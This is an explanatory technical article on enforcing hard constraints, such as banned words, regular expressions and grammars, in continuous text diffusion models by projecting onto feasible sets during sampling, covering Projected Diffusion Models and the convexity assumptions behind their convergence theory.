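# Projection onto constraint sets during diffusion sampling, and why text makes it a non-convex problem

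## What does it mean to generate text as continuous vectors under a hard constraint?

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text and generates new text by sampling from them. It represents text as tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Continuous text diffusion instead starts with a random vector at every position, removes noise from all the vectors together over many steps, and turns them into tokens only at the end.

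Users sometimes need output that obeys a rule without exception. For example, a program may require a valid date, or a company may forbid its chatbot to use a certain word. Such rules are simple to enforce in left-to-right models but not in continuous ones, which have no text to check until the last step. One possible solution is projection, which moves the vectors to the nearest permitted point during sampling.

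### Left-to-right models and the rules they can obey

A left-to-right model, also known as an autoregressive model, splits the probability of a text $w_1 \dots w_n$ into a product:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = p(w_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

At each step the network reads the tokens written so far, the prefix, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token and appends it to the prefix. It doesn't change earlier tokens.

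A hard constraint is a rule that every output must satisfy. That separates it from a preference: a model that is cheerful 95% of the time is a cheerful model, but a program that can't parse 5% of its inputs is broken. Mathematically, the rule picks out a set of permitted strings, the feasible set, and a string is either in it or not. Four kinds of constraint cover most of the cases that matter here:

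- A banned word: the output never contains "guaranteed".
- A required word: the output contains "refund" somewhere.
- A regular expression, which is a compact pattern for strings: `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{4}` permits 555-0199 and every other string of three digits, a hyphen and four digits.
- A context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules: if S may become (S), SS or nothing at all, the grammar permits exactly the strings of matched brackets, such as (()()).

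Every regular expression has a corresponding finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The telephone pattern needs ten states. Nine of them record how many correct characters the machine has read, from zero to eight. The machine enters the tenth when a character breaks the pattern, and it stays there for the rest of the string. It accepts a string if it finishes in the state for eight correct characters.

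Automata can also express the two word rules. An automaton that requires "refund" moves to an accepting state once it has read the word, and stays there. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states bans the word instead. Because a word can span several tokens, banning a word often takes more than banning a single token. A finite automaton can't check matched brackets of any depth, because the number of open brackets has no limit and the automaton has only finitely many states.

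Suppose a left-to-right model has written "555-" under the telephone rule. The automaton has read four correct characters, and the next must be a digit. The sampler sets the probability of every unsuitable token to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws. It keeps the tokens "01" and "0199", but "01992" is too long. In general, the sampler keeps a token only if at least one permitted string begins with the prefix plus that token. Each kept token therefore leaves at least one way to finish, so the next step always has a candidate, and the finished string is guaranteed to obey the rule. For a context-free grammar, the sampler tracks the state of a parser, including the brackets still open, and otherwise works the same way.

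The guarantee can fail when the output length is limited, because a permitted ending must also fit into the remaining tokens. A sampler that ignores the limit can run out of tokens with a bracket still open. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) steers continuous diffusion models towards text that matches a regular expression, and reports that this is more reliable than left-to-right constrained decoding when tokens are limited.

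A more basic limitation is that most constrained decoding methods depend on a prefix generated from left to right, as *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) points out, so they do not carry over directly to diffusion models.

### Masked diffusion

A diffusion model trains a network to restore real data that has been gradually corrupted. To generate something new, the sampler starts from fully corrupted data and applies the network repeatedly.

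Diffusion models usually corrupt text by replacing tokens with a special mask token. Masked diffusion therefore starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. At each step the network outputs a per-position prediction, which gives each position its own probability distribution over tokens and treats these distributions as independent. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes masking as the predominant approach in recent work. An alternative is to replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary.

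The attraction of generating text by diffusion is speed. DiffusionGemma, which diffuses over discrete tokens, refines 256 tokens in parallel and averages about 1,500 output tokens per second on a single graphics processor (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*).

A half-finished masked text has gaps, but the tokens between them are real, so a checker can still test whether any permitted string fits the pattern. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) builds on this test for languages such as C++ and the data format JSON.

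### Continuous text diffusion

*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the continuous version. Its model replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and learns these embeddings together with the rest of the network. A text of $n$ tokens becomes a sequence of $n$ vectors, written $e$ below.

Training adds random noise to $e$. In a common form,

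$$z_t = \alpha_t e + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ consists of independent Gaussian random numbers and $t$ runs from 0 (almost clean) to 1 (almost pure noise). The result $z_t$ is the noisy state. From $z_t$ and $t$ the network, or denoiser, computes a clean estimate $\hat e$, its prediction of the finished sequence.

*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) presents Plaid, a model whose network first predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The clean estimate $\hat e$ at each position is then the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the estimate lies two fifths of the way along the line from the embedding of "cat" to the embedding of "dog". That point may not be the embedding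 of any token.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the sampler computes a clean estimate from the current noisy state, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before to get the next state. Early estimates are blurred averages over many possible texts, and they become sharper as sampling continues.

The same network also supplies the score, the gradient of the log density, $\nabla_z \log p_t(z)$. Here $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy states at noise level $t$, and the score points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. If the clean estimate is the exact average of the possible clean sequences given $z_t$, then

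$$\nabla_z \log p_t(z_t) = \frac{\alpha_t \hat e - z_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

So the score points from the current state towards the (scaled) clean estimate. A Langevin step uses it to sample: move a small distance along the score, then add a little fresh noise,

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z \log p_t(z) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,$$

with step size $\eta$ and new Gaussian noise $\xi$. Many small steps of this kind produce approximate samples from $p_t$. The noise is essential, since without it the state would simply climb to a nearby peak of the density.

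At the end of sampling, each vector has to be converted to a token. One way is to choose the token with the nearest embedding. The other is to have a network output probabilities and choose the most probable token. Li and colleagues used the second method for the final text, but found that their model's vectors often failed to settle on a single word. Part of their remedy was "clamping", which replaces each vector in the clean estimate with the nearest word embedding before the sampler adds noise again. Clamping is a simple projection whose only constraint is that each vector must be a word embedding.

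How well a rule about tokens works depends on the step that decodes vectors into tokens. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a vector shrinks without changing direction, its nearest embedding can switch to that of a different token with a shorter vector, so the method compares directions. *CoDAR* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens different decoders could recover from a network's hidden states. A linear classifier that saw one position at a time recovered 15.4% from 64-dimensional vectors and 29.7% from 768-dimensional ones. A decoder that read the whole sequence recovered 84.1% and 91.5%. Hidden states mix in information from neighbouring words, so decoding should be easier for a model with one fixed embedding per token.

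### Where continuous text diffusion stands in 2026

For several years the continuous approach looked weaker. Plaid's largest version, with about a billion parameters, beat the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in likelihood, but Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated that their method needed 64 times the computation of a left-to-right model to do equally well.

That changed in 2026, when Chen, Liang and colleagues reported in *LangFlow* a generative perplexity of 36.5 after training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 104.9 for the masked model MDLM and 77.7 for Duo, which corrupts text with random tokens. Generative perplexity measures how improbable the samples are under a separate language model, so lower is better. In *ELF*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) then reached 24 in only 32 sampling steps with Embedded Language Flows, a model of 105 million parameters.

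These scores somewhat overstate the quality of the models' text, because repetitive text is also unsurprising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LangFlow's samples have lower entropy (roughly, less variety of words) than those of some discrete models.

Comparisons of training computation are harder to manipulate. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Plaid with a modern architecture and trained it on the same data as its rivals. To match a left-to-right model's loss, the rebuilt version needed about 20 times the computation, compared with 14 times for MDLM and 22 for Duo. Much of the old 64-fold gap therefore seems to have come from the set-up, though the remaining gap is large for all three models.

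The largest test so far is Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*. Its 8-billion-parameter version averages 71.16 on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 70.22 for a masked model from a matched training pipeline. The lead depends on using 256 denoising steps per block of text; with 32 steps and a different sampler, the average is 70.18. Both models started from the weights of a left-to-right model, so this is not evidence that continuous diffusion can learn as much from scratch. LLaCO, another 8-billion-parameter model, scores higher than the masked model Dream-7B on the MATH benchmark (62.12 to 51.20) but lower on the coding test HumanEval (48.17 to 54.27).

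Bertolani and colleagues had suggested earlier in the year that continuous diffusion may be misaligned with the discrete nature of language. The October results make that hard to defend as a claim about text quality at this scale, but it may still hold for following rules.

### Rules without a prefix

Sigma and LLaCO both generate text block by block, so the finished blocks serve as a kind of prefix. Once Sigma has finished a block of 32 tokens, those tokens are fixed, and a checker can read them. It can't read the current block, because all 32 vectors change at every step and none of them is a token yet.

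The sampler could instead enforce a ban on a single token by deleting that token from the predictions at each position, because the rule applies to every position separately. This method can fail when a rule links positions. Suppose a text has two tokens and the only permitted strings are "()" and "ab". If the network assigns them equal probability, it predicts "(" or "a" with probability one half each for the first position, and ")" or "b" with the same probabilities for the second. Each of these tokens occurs in a permitted string, so the sampler has nothing to delete. But drawing the two tokens independently also produces "(b" and "a)", so half of all outputs break the rule.

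A left-to-right model avoids this because its second draw depends on its first. Diffusion can get the same effect by conditioning, that is, keeping only the valid outcomes and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In the example, "()" and "ab" would each have probability one half. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes how to do this exactly, at every denoising step, for any rule that a finite automaton can express. However, this method chooses tokens at each step, and a continuous sampler needs vectors to continue.

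Enforcing the constraint only after sampling ends doesn't help much either. If one run in a thousand satisfies it by chance, a user who discards the failures needs a thousand runs on average to get one that passes. If the user repairs the final text instead, the model has already fitted the other tokens to the wrong ones.

This is a reason to apply the constraint during sampling, while every position can still change. Guidance adds a gradient term to each step that pushes the state towards the goal but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. Projection would enforce the constraint by replacing the state with the nearest point in the feasible set. But for text, the feasible set contains strings, while the state is a list of vectors, so "nearest" is undefined until we specify which vectors are permitted.

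## How does projection during diffusion sampling work?

Projection replaces a point $x$ with the nearest point of a feasible set $C$. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, this is a minimisation problem:

$$P_C(x) = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\min}\; \|y - x\|_2^2$$

In words, $P_C(x)$ is the point $y$ in $C$ with the smallest squared distance to $x$.

For example, let $C$ be the unit disc, which contains every point of the plane within distance 1 of the origin. The point (3, 4) is at distance $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ from the origin, so it has to move at least 4 units to reach the disc. Moving exactly 4 units straight towards the origin takes it to (0.6, 0.8), so that is its projection. A point already in the disc, such as (0.3, 0.4), stays where it is.

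If a sampler's last operation is an exact projection, its output satisfies the constraint. Earlier projections are therefore justified only if they improve the quality of the samples.

### Projected Diffusion Models

In *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024) project the sample onto the constraint set at every sampling step. Their method changes only the sampler, so it can add a new constraint to a model after training. They tested it on images, video and human motion, but not on text.

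They start from the Langevin step. Its noise shrinks as sampling goes on, so the last steps are close to plain gradient ascent on the log density. The authors therefore treat sampling as an optimisation problem and add the rule as a constraint:

$$\text{minimise } -\sum_{t} \log p_t(z_t) \quad \text{subject to } z_t \in C \text{ for every } t$$

This is a loose description of sampling. An optimiser looks for the most probable output, while a sampler should produce many different outputs in proportion to their probability. But it does suggest a standard tool, projected gradient descent, which follows each gradient step with a projection. Applied to the Langevin step, it gives

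$$z \leftarrow P_C\!\left(z + \eta_t \nabla_z \log p_t(z) + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\,\xi\right).$$

Suppose the state is at (0.6, 0.8) on the edge of the unit disc, and the score and noise together move it to (1.2, 0.9). That point is 1.5 from the origin, so the projection divides both coordinates by 1.5 and returns (0.8, 0.6). The projection keeps the state in the disc but still lets it move along the edge.

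The full algorithm has an outer loop over $T$ noise levels and an inner loop of $M$ updates at each level:

1. Draw a starting state of pure noise at the highest level, $t = T$.
2. Set the step size for the current level to $\eta_t = \sigma_t^2 / (2\sigma_T^2)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise at level $t$.
3. Apply the projected update $M$ times, with a new score and new noise each time.
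4. Pass the result to the next lower level and return to step 2. After the lowest level, output the state.

Christopher and colleagues used 10 levels with 100 updates each, or 1,000 projections per sample if the sampler skips none. Substituting the step size into $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ gives the fresh noise a scale of $\sigma_t/\sigma_T$, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every level. Small updates can't move a permitted state far outside $C$, so late projections make only small corrections.

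Some projections, such as projection onto the disc, have a simple formula. Others need an iterative solver, and running one 1,000 times is slow. The paper reduces the time with warm starts, in which the solver begins from the solution it found at the previous update, which is usually close to the new one. A user can also save time by skipping projection in the early steps, but this lowers sample quality somewhat.

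A single projection at the end of sampling finds the closest permitted point, even if that point is improbable under the model. Repairing a finished text has the same drawback. When the sampler projects earlier, the remaining score steps can still adjust the rest of the sample.

### The 2024 experiments

The experiments compared the method with three baselines. The first used the same kind of score model but projected only at the last step. The second was a conditional model, which receives the desired property as an extra input during training and sampling but doesn't enforce it. The third was the conditional model with a projection at the end. Image quality was measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better.

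In the porosity experiment, a diffusion model generated microscope images of a material with a required porosity, meaning the proportion of the area that is damaged. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a pixel below zero counts as damaged. If too few pixels are damaged, the projection moves the undamaged pixels closest to zero just below it until the count is right, and it does the reverse if too many are damaged. For example, if an image has pixels −0.8, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and three must be damaged, the projection moves 0.2 to just below zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training images came from a single microscope picture, and the required porosities were far from those in the training images.

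The gravity experiment generated short videos of a falling object, whose position in each frame had to match the equations of motion exactly. The projection erases the object and redraws it in the correct place. Like any projection, this leaves a correct frame unchanged, but it constructs a permitted frame directly instead of searching for the nearest one.

| Method | When it projects | Porosity FID | Gravity FID |
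|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Diffusion Models | Every step | 30.7 ± 6.8 | 26.5 ± 1.7 |
| Score model | Last step only | 41.7 ± 12.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Conditional model | Never | 31.7 ± 15.6 | 22.5 ± 0.1 |
| Conditional model | Last step only | 46.4 ± 10.7 | 53.0 ± 0.3 |

The damage is clearest in the two conditional rows. With a final projection, the FID of the gravity videos rose from 22.5 to 53.0. Some of that loss probably comes from the crude erase-and-redraw operation, but Christopher and colleagues used the same operation at every step and got an FID of 26.5. The porosity results show the same pattern, though their error ranges overlap.

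Without projection, the conditional model never placed the object exactly right. Projected Diffusion Models placed it exactly right every time, even under the Moon's gravity, although all the training videos showed objects falling on Earth.

The human-motion experiment used HumanML3D, a dataset of moving three-dimensional figures with text descriptions. The projection set each figure's lowest point to floor height, so that it neither sank into the floor nor floated above it, and fixed the lengths of the torso and limbs. The method had no floor violations and an FID of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a conditional model of the same architecture. PhysDiff, an earlier method that corrects the motion with a physics simulator during sampling, reached 0.43 on its best schedule but still left some sinking and floating. The paper describes its own score as on par with the best, but it is higher, and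 so worse, than every other score reported. Enforcing the constraints exactly therefore seems to have reduced quality somewhat in this experiment. The paper reports no result for projecting only at the end, so we can't tell from this experiment whether repeated projection helped.

Sampling time depended heavily on the projection. A porosity sample took 27 seconds, compared with 26 when projecting only once at the end. A human-motion sample took 682 seconds, compared with 14 for the conditional model, partly because the projection ran on CPUs rather than GPUs.

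Repeated projection also may not work with every kind of diffusion model. With a network trained on a different objective, a variational bound on the likelihood, the FID rose to 113.8 for gravity and 388.2 for porosity.

Some independent evidence supports enforcing constraints before the last step. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) enforces linear equations by drawing samples that satisfy them, not by moving to the nearest point that does. Enforcing the equations only at the last diffusion step guaranteed that they held but didn't improve the images. Enforcing them at intermediate steps as well kept the guarantee and improved FID over the unconstrained models.

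### Choosing what to project

Projected Diffusion Models project the noisy state. But a constraint normally describes finished data, and adding noise to a valid sample usually violates it. Projecting the noisy state can therefore move it away from the states on which the network was trained. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that this pulls the sampler away from the learned distribution.

Projecting the noisy state can give the wrong token. Suppose a toy language has two tokens with embeddings +1 and −1, and the feasible set contains only those two numbers. If the correct token is +1 and the noise level has $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, the noisy state is $0.6 + 0.8\varepsilon$. This is negative about 23% of the time, and projection then gives −1 instead of +1.

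The clean estimate is less fragile than the noisy state because it uses context. If the noisy state is −0.2 but the neighbouring words give +1 a 95% probability, Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability of about 93% for +1. The clean estimate is then $0.93 \times 1 + 0.07 \times (-1) = 0.86$, which projects to +1. Li and colleagues' clamping projects the clean estimate in this way.

Projecting the clean estimate has a different weakness early in sampling, when the estimate is poor. If the estimate is 0.02, the two tokens are almost equally likely, but an exact projection still moves it all the way to +1.

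Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, use a softer correction. At each step their sampler computes the clean estimate $\hat x$, replaces it with the point $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{dist}_C(x)^2,$$

and then adds noise again to reach the next noisy state. The first term keeps $x$ near the estimate, and the second pulls it towards $C$. For the point (3, 4) and the unit disc, $\eta\lambda = 1$ moves the point halfway to its projection, to (1.8, 2.4), while $\eta\lambda = 9$ moves it nine tenths of the way, to (0.84, 1.12). The weight $\lambda$ grows during sampling, so the rule becomes dominant only once the estimates are reliable.

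In one test, every atom of a protein had to lie inside a box but outside a cone-shaped region within it. All of the method's outputs met this constraint, and 97.8% were also realistic proteins. The best baseline, which used guidance, reached 24.2%. In a harder task that required exact bonds with another molecule, all outputs again met the constraint but only 21% were realistic, so a sampler can satisfy a constraint every time and still produce mostly unusable results.

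Correcting the clean estimate directly can also make it internally inconsistent. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) found in *Predict-Project-Renoise* that this introduced sudden jumps into simulated physical processes that should be continuous. The equivalent in text would be replacing one word in a sentence and leaving the grammar around it wrong.

Their own sampler instead adjusts the noisy state until the denoiser's output satisfies the rule. If $c$ measures the violation and $d$ is the denoiser, the sampler minimises $c(d(z))$ over $z$, rather than $c(z)$. Because the network computes all positions of the clean estimate together, a change that corrects one position can also adjust the others. The drawback is that each correction requires computing gradients through the whole denoiser.

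Latent image models run diffusion on a compressed representation of an image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. A rule about pixels doesn't directly specify which latents are allowed. Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, therefore decode the latent at each step, measure how far the image is from obeying the rule, and use gradients through the decoder to adjust the latent. They repeat this until the error falls below a chosen tolerance.

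Projecting the decoded output can give a different result from projecting the latent, because a decoder can stretch distances unevenly. Suppose a decoder leaves negative numbers unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 10, the current latent is 0, and the permitted outputs are −2 and 5. The current latent decodes to 0, so the nearest permitted output is −2, which needs a latent of −2. But a latent of 0.5 decodes to 5 and is closer to the current latent, so projecting the latent would lead to an output of 5 instead.

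Zampini and colleagues report that their method satisfied the porosity constraint exactly, with an FID less than half that of Projected Diffusion Models. The projection method is not the only difference between the two, because their underlying latent model also makes better images. The result was much weaker when a trained classifier defined the constraint. In that experiment, the share of images showing a forbidden cartoon character fell from 33% to 10%.

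A decoder also doesn't remove noise, so it turns a noisy latent into a noisy image. A sampler can still count the dark pixels in that image because every pixel has a value throughout sampling. There is no such count for text, and even the clean estimate consists of vectors, not tokens. Choosing the most probable token at each position is a discontinuous step. A small change in a vector usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient through this choice is zero almost everywhere. A sampler for text therefore has to apply the rule to the denoiser's token probabilities or work out which vectors decode to permitted strings.

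## What does convexity guarantee?

A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex. The set {−1, +1} from the toy language is not, because 0 lies between its two points but isn't in the set. Much of the theory of projection assumes a convex feasible set, and papers often say that convexity "guarantees" that a method works. That can mean four different things:

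- Feasibility: the output lies in the feasible set.
- Uniqueness: every point has exactly one nearest feasible point.
- Solvability: a solver can find that point.
- Correct sampling: the outputs follow the model's own distribution, restricted to the feasible set and rescaled.

Feasibility doesn't require convexity. The other three are much harder to get without it.

### Feasibility

Projection requires a nearest feasible point, which exists whenever the feasible set is non-empty and closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (Gutev, 2026) derives this for Euclidean space from the fact that distance always reaches a minimum on a closed and bounded set. So if the sampler ends with an exact projection onto a non-empty closed set, the output is feasible, however irregular the set's shape. Every finite set of vectors is closed,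 so this also holds for text.

The porosity rule defines a set that doesn't include its boundary, so a nearest point may not exist. A pixel counts as damaged only if its value is strictly below zero, and no negative number is the closest to zero: −0.001 is closer than −0.01, and −0.0001 is closer still. The projection therefore uses a value slightly below zero.

The soft correction used for proteins doesn't give exact feasibility either, because it moves the estimate only part of the way to the constraint set. Christopher and colleagues set the weight to infinity at the last step to make the final structures exactly feasible.

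### Uniqueness

On a closed convex set, the nearest point is also unique. Suppose a point had two nearest points, each 5 units away from it and 6 units apart. Their midpoint would also belong to the set but would be only $\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$ units away, so the two points couldn't have been the nearest. The same argument rules out every other tie.

Projection onto a closed convex set also never increases distances:

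$$\|P_C(x) - P_C(y)\| \le \|x - y\|$$

Projection onto a convex set is nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. In a sampler, an error of size 0.1 before the projection is therefore at most 0.1 afterwards. Projection onto the non-convex set {−1, +1}, however, can increase an error. The points 0.01 and −0.01 are 0.02 apart, but their projections are 2 apart.

In Euclidean space, closed convex sets are the only closed sets that contain a unique nearest point to every point in the space. Bunt and Motzkin proved this independently in the 1930s, as *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) recounts. If a rule permits two or more strings, each represented by a single point, those points do not form a convex set, so some states will be equally close to two of them. Changing the distance may not remove these ties,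 because *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets* (Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2007) extended the result, under technical conditions, to a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The reach of a set measures how close to the set such ties can occur. It is the largest distance $r$ such that every point less than $r$ from the set has a unique nearest point. A convex set has infinite reach. A circle (the curve without its inside) has a reach equal to its radius, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. For a finite set of points, the reach is half the smallest gap between points, so {0, 1, 5} has a reach of 0.5. An L-shaped region has a reach of zero, because a point just outside the inner corner can be equally close to both arms.

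A related condition is prox-regularity. Roughly, a set is prox-regular if each of its points has a neighbourhood, whose size can vary from point to point, in which nearest points are unique. The protein method's theory relies on this condition. Under that theory, the soft correction has a solution for any closed, non-empty set, but the solution is guaranteed to be unique only near the feasible set. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that highly non-convex protein constraints may not be prox-regular.

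A finite set of texts is always prox-regular, but its reach can be small compared with the errors in a clean estimate. Suppose a text in the toy language has 100 tokens, and the rule permits two texts that differ in only one token. Those texts are 2 apart, so the reach is 1. If the clean estimate is off by 0.3 at every position, it is $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$ from the correct text, three times the reach. The projection still finds the correct text, because an estimate of 0.7 is closer to +1 than to −1. But other estimates at that distance can be equally close to both texts, so the reach no longer guarantees a unique projection.

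Random noise almost never produces an exact tie. States near a tie are a more common problem, because a small error there can change the result completely.

Convexity also helps diffusion models because averages of feasible points are feasible. The exact denoiser's estimate of the clean output is an average of possible outputs, so if all the training data lie in a closed convex set, the estimate does too. In *Denoising as Projection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a stronger guarantee for data that fill a compact (closed and bounded) convex set with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in it. The distance between the exact denoiser's estimate and the true projection is then at most a constant times the noise level, so the estimate approaches the projection as the noise falls. For smooth curved surfaces, their guarantee holds only locally. For text, the average of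 two permitted strings' embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any string.

### Solvability

Finding the nearest point means minimising a distance over the feasible set. If the set is convex, every local minimum is also the global one, so a solver that keeps reducing the distance can't get stuck at a point farther away.

On a non-convex set, a solver can stop at a feasible point that isn't the projection. Suppose the feasible set consists of two intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 2 to 3, and the point to project is 0. The projection is −1, the nearest feasible point. But a solver that starts at 3 and moves toward 0 in small feasible steps will stop at 2, because every feasible point nearby is further from 0. With more complicated constraints, a solver may not find any feasible point.

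But projecting onto a non-convex set can be easy if the set has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. The porosity set, for example, is non-convex because the two-pixel images (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) each have one damaged pixel, while their midpoint (0, 0) has none. Yet sorting the pixels by value is enough to find which ones to change.

### Correct sampling

*Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec, 2016) gives the standard result on projected Langevin sampling. The target density is proportional to $e^{-f(x)}$ inside a set $K$ and zero outside it. The function $f$ is the potential, and its negative gradient is the score. Each step is the same projected Langevin update that Projected Diffusion Models use, with a fixed step size.

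The theorem assumes that $K$ is a convex body that contains a ball of radius 1 around the origin and fits inside a ball of radius $R$. It also assumes that $f$ is convex, which makes the density log-concave, so it can't have separate peaks. The gradient of $f$ must have length at most $L$ and change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance.

The error $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any event. In $n$ dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices is

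$$\frac{R^6 n^7}{\varepsilon^8} \;\text{ for a uniform target, and }\; \frac{R^6 \max(n, RL, R\beta)^{12}}{\varepsilon^{12}} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The proof compares two copies of an idealised, continuous version of the process. They start at different points and receive mirrored noise along the line between them. Whenever a copy hits the boundary, the boundary pushes it inwards. Because $K$ is convex, this push never moves the copies apart, and because $f$ is convex, the gradient doesn't either. Random motion therefore brings them together, and from then on they move as one, so the starting point no longer matters. For a uniform target, copies that start a distance $d$ apart are still separate at time $t$ with probability at most $d/\sqrt{2\pi t}$, which is about 8% for $d = 2$ and $t = 100$. The rest of the proof bounds the error from using discrete steps instead of continuous motion.

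The step counts are far too large to explain the image experiments. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 dimensions, so $n^{12}$ alone is above $10^{57}$, while Projected Diffusion Models used 100 updates per noise level. These are upper bounds, and Bubeck and colleagues suspected that the method is faster in practice, but the theorem can't show that 100 updates are enough.

For text, the log-concavity assumption holds in the early sampling steps, when the state is mostly noise, and fails in the later ones, when the sampler settles on particular words. If the two tokens of the toy language are equally likely, the density of the noisy state is the sum of two bell curves centred at $\alpha_t$ and $-\alpha_t$, each with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. This sum is log-concave only while $\alpha_t \le \sigma_t$, which means $\sigma_t$ is at least about 0.71. At lower noise levels, the density has two peaks.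 By $\sigma_t = 0.2$, the density halfway between them is about 80,000 times lower than at the peaks.

*Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (Lamperski, 2020) allows $f$ to be non-convex but still requires the constraint set to be compact and convex. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the sampled and target distributions, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. After $T$ steps it shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps.

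When the density has several peaks, the constants in the bound may grow like $e^{3D^2\ell/4}$ at the usual noise level, where $D$ is the diameter of the set and $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. For the toy language at $\sigma_t = 0.2$, confined to the interval from −1 to 1, $D$ is 2 and $\ell$ is about 575, so this factor is above $e^{1700}$ and the bound is no longer useful. A sampler that has settled near one peak has to wait for noise to carry it across the gap to another. Diffusion models avoid much of this waiting by starting with heavy noise, where there is only one peak, and lowering the noise gradually. But these theorems are about a single fixed density, so they don't show that the gradual approach still works once projection changes the states.

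A sampler that converges may still converge to the wrong distribution. *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing* (2026) proves that projected Langevin sampling with smooth non-convex potentials converges exponentially fast, but to the sampler's own long-run distribution, which depends on the step size. One reason for the mismatch is that projection moves every point outside the set onto its boundary, so a sampler with a fixed step size leaves some of its samples exactly there. A target with an ordinary density would have no samples exactly on the boundary.

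The assumption that the constraint set is convex is harder to relax. In *Penalized Overdamped and Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms for Constrained Sampling*, Gürbüzbalaban, Hu and Zhu (2022) compare their methods with the closest earlier ones, and every result in the comparison requires a convex set. Their methods replace projection with a penalty for leaving the set. They note that with a non-convex potential and approximate gradients, some constants can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

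*Convergence error analysis of reflected gradient Langevin dynamics for non-convex constrained optimization* (Sato, Takeda and colleagues, 2022) does allow a non-convex set, provided it is bounded and connected and has a very smooth boundary. The method reflects each outside point across the boundary instead of placing it on the boundary. The random part of each step has a fixed length, so a small step size keeps the state within the region where its nearest point in the set is unique. The paper proves an optimisation result, a bound on how far the best value found is from the optimum.

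The number of steps in this result depends on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the process's position stops depending on where it started. If the constraint set is shaped like two large rooms joined by a narrow corridor, the gap is small because the process rarely enters the corridor. If the rooms aren't connected, the process never crosses between them. A finite set of permitted texts is an extreme case, because every text is a separate point, so a sampler that stays inside the set and takes only small steps can't move from one text to another.

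### The theorems behind Projected Diffusion Models

Christopher and colleagues support Projected Diffusion Models with a theorem and two corollaries, all under the assumption that the feasible set is convex. Let $U(z)$ be one Langevin step from $z$ without projection, and let Error be the squared distance to the set. The theorem states that after enough updates at a given noise level,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Error}(U(z))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Error}(U(P_C(z)))\big].$$

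So on average, a step from the projected state ends at least as close to the feasible set as a step from the unprojected state. This would explain why violations shrink during sampling, but it doesn't establish whether the samples have the right distribution.

The theorem also assumes that $\nabla \log p_t$ is "convex", which is unclear because a gradient is a vector. The proof treats the quantity to be minimised, $-\log p_t$, as convex, so the intended assumption seems to be that the density is log-concave. The proof uses this assumption to conclude that enough gradient steps will reach the global optimum, but they may not if the density has more than one peak. For example, if +1 has a probability of 95% in the toy language and $\sigma_t = 0.2$, gradient steps from a state near −1 still lead to the small peak near −1.

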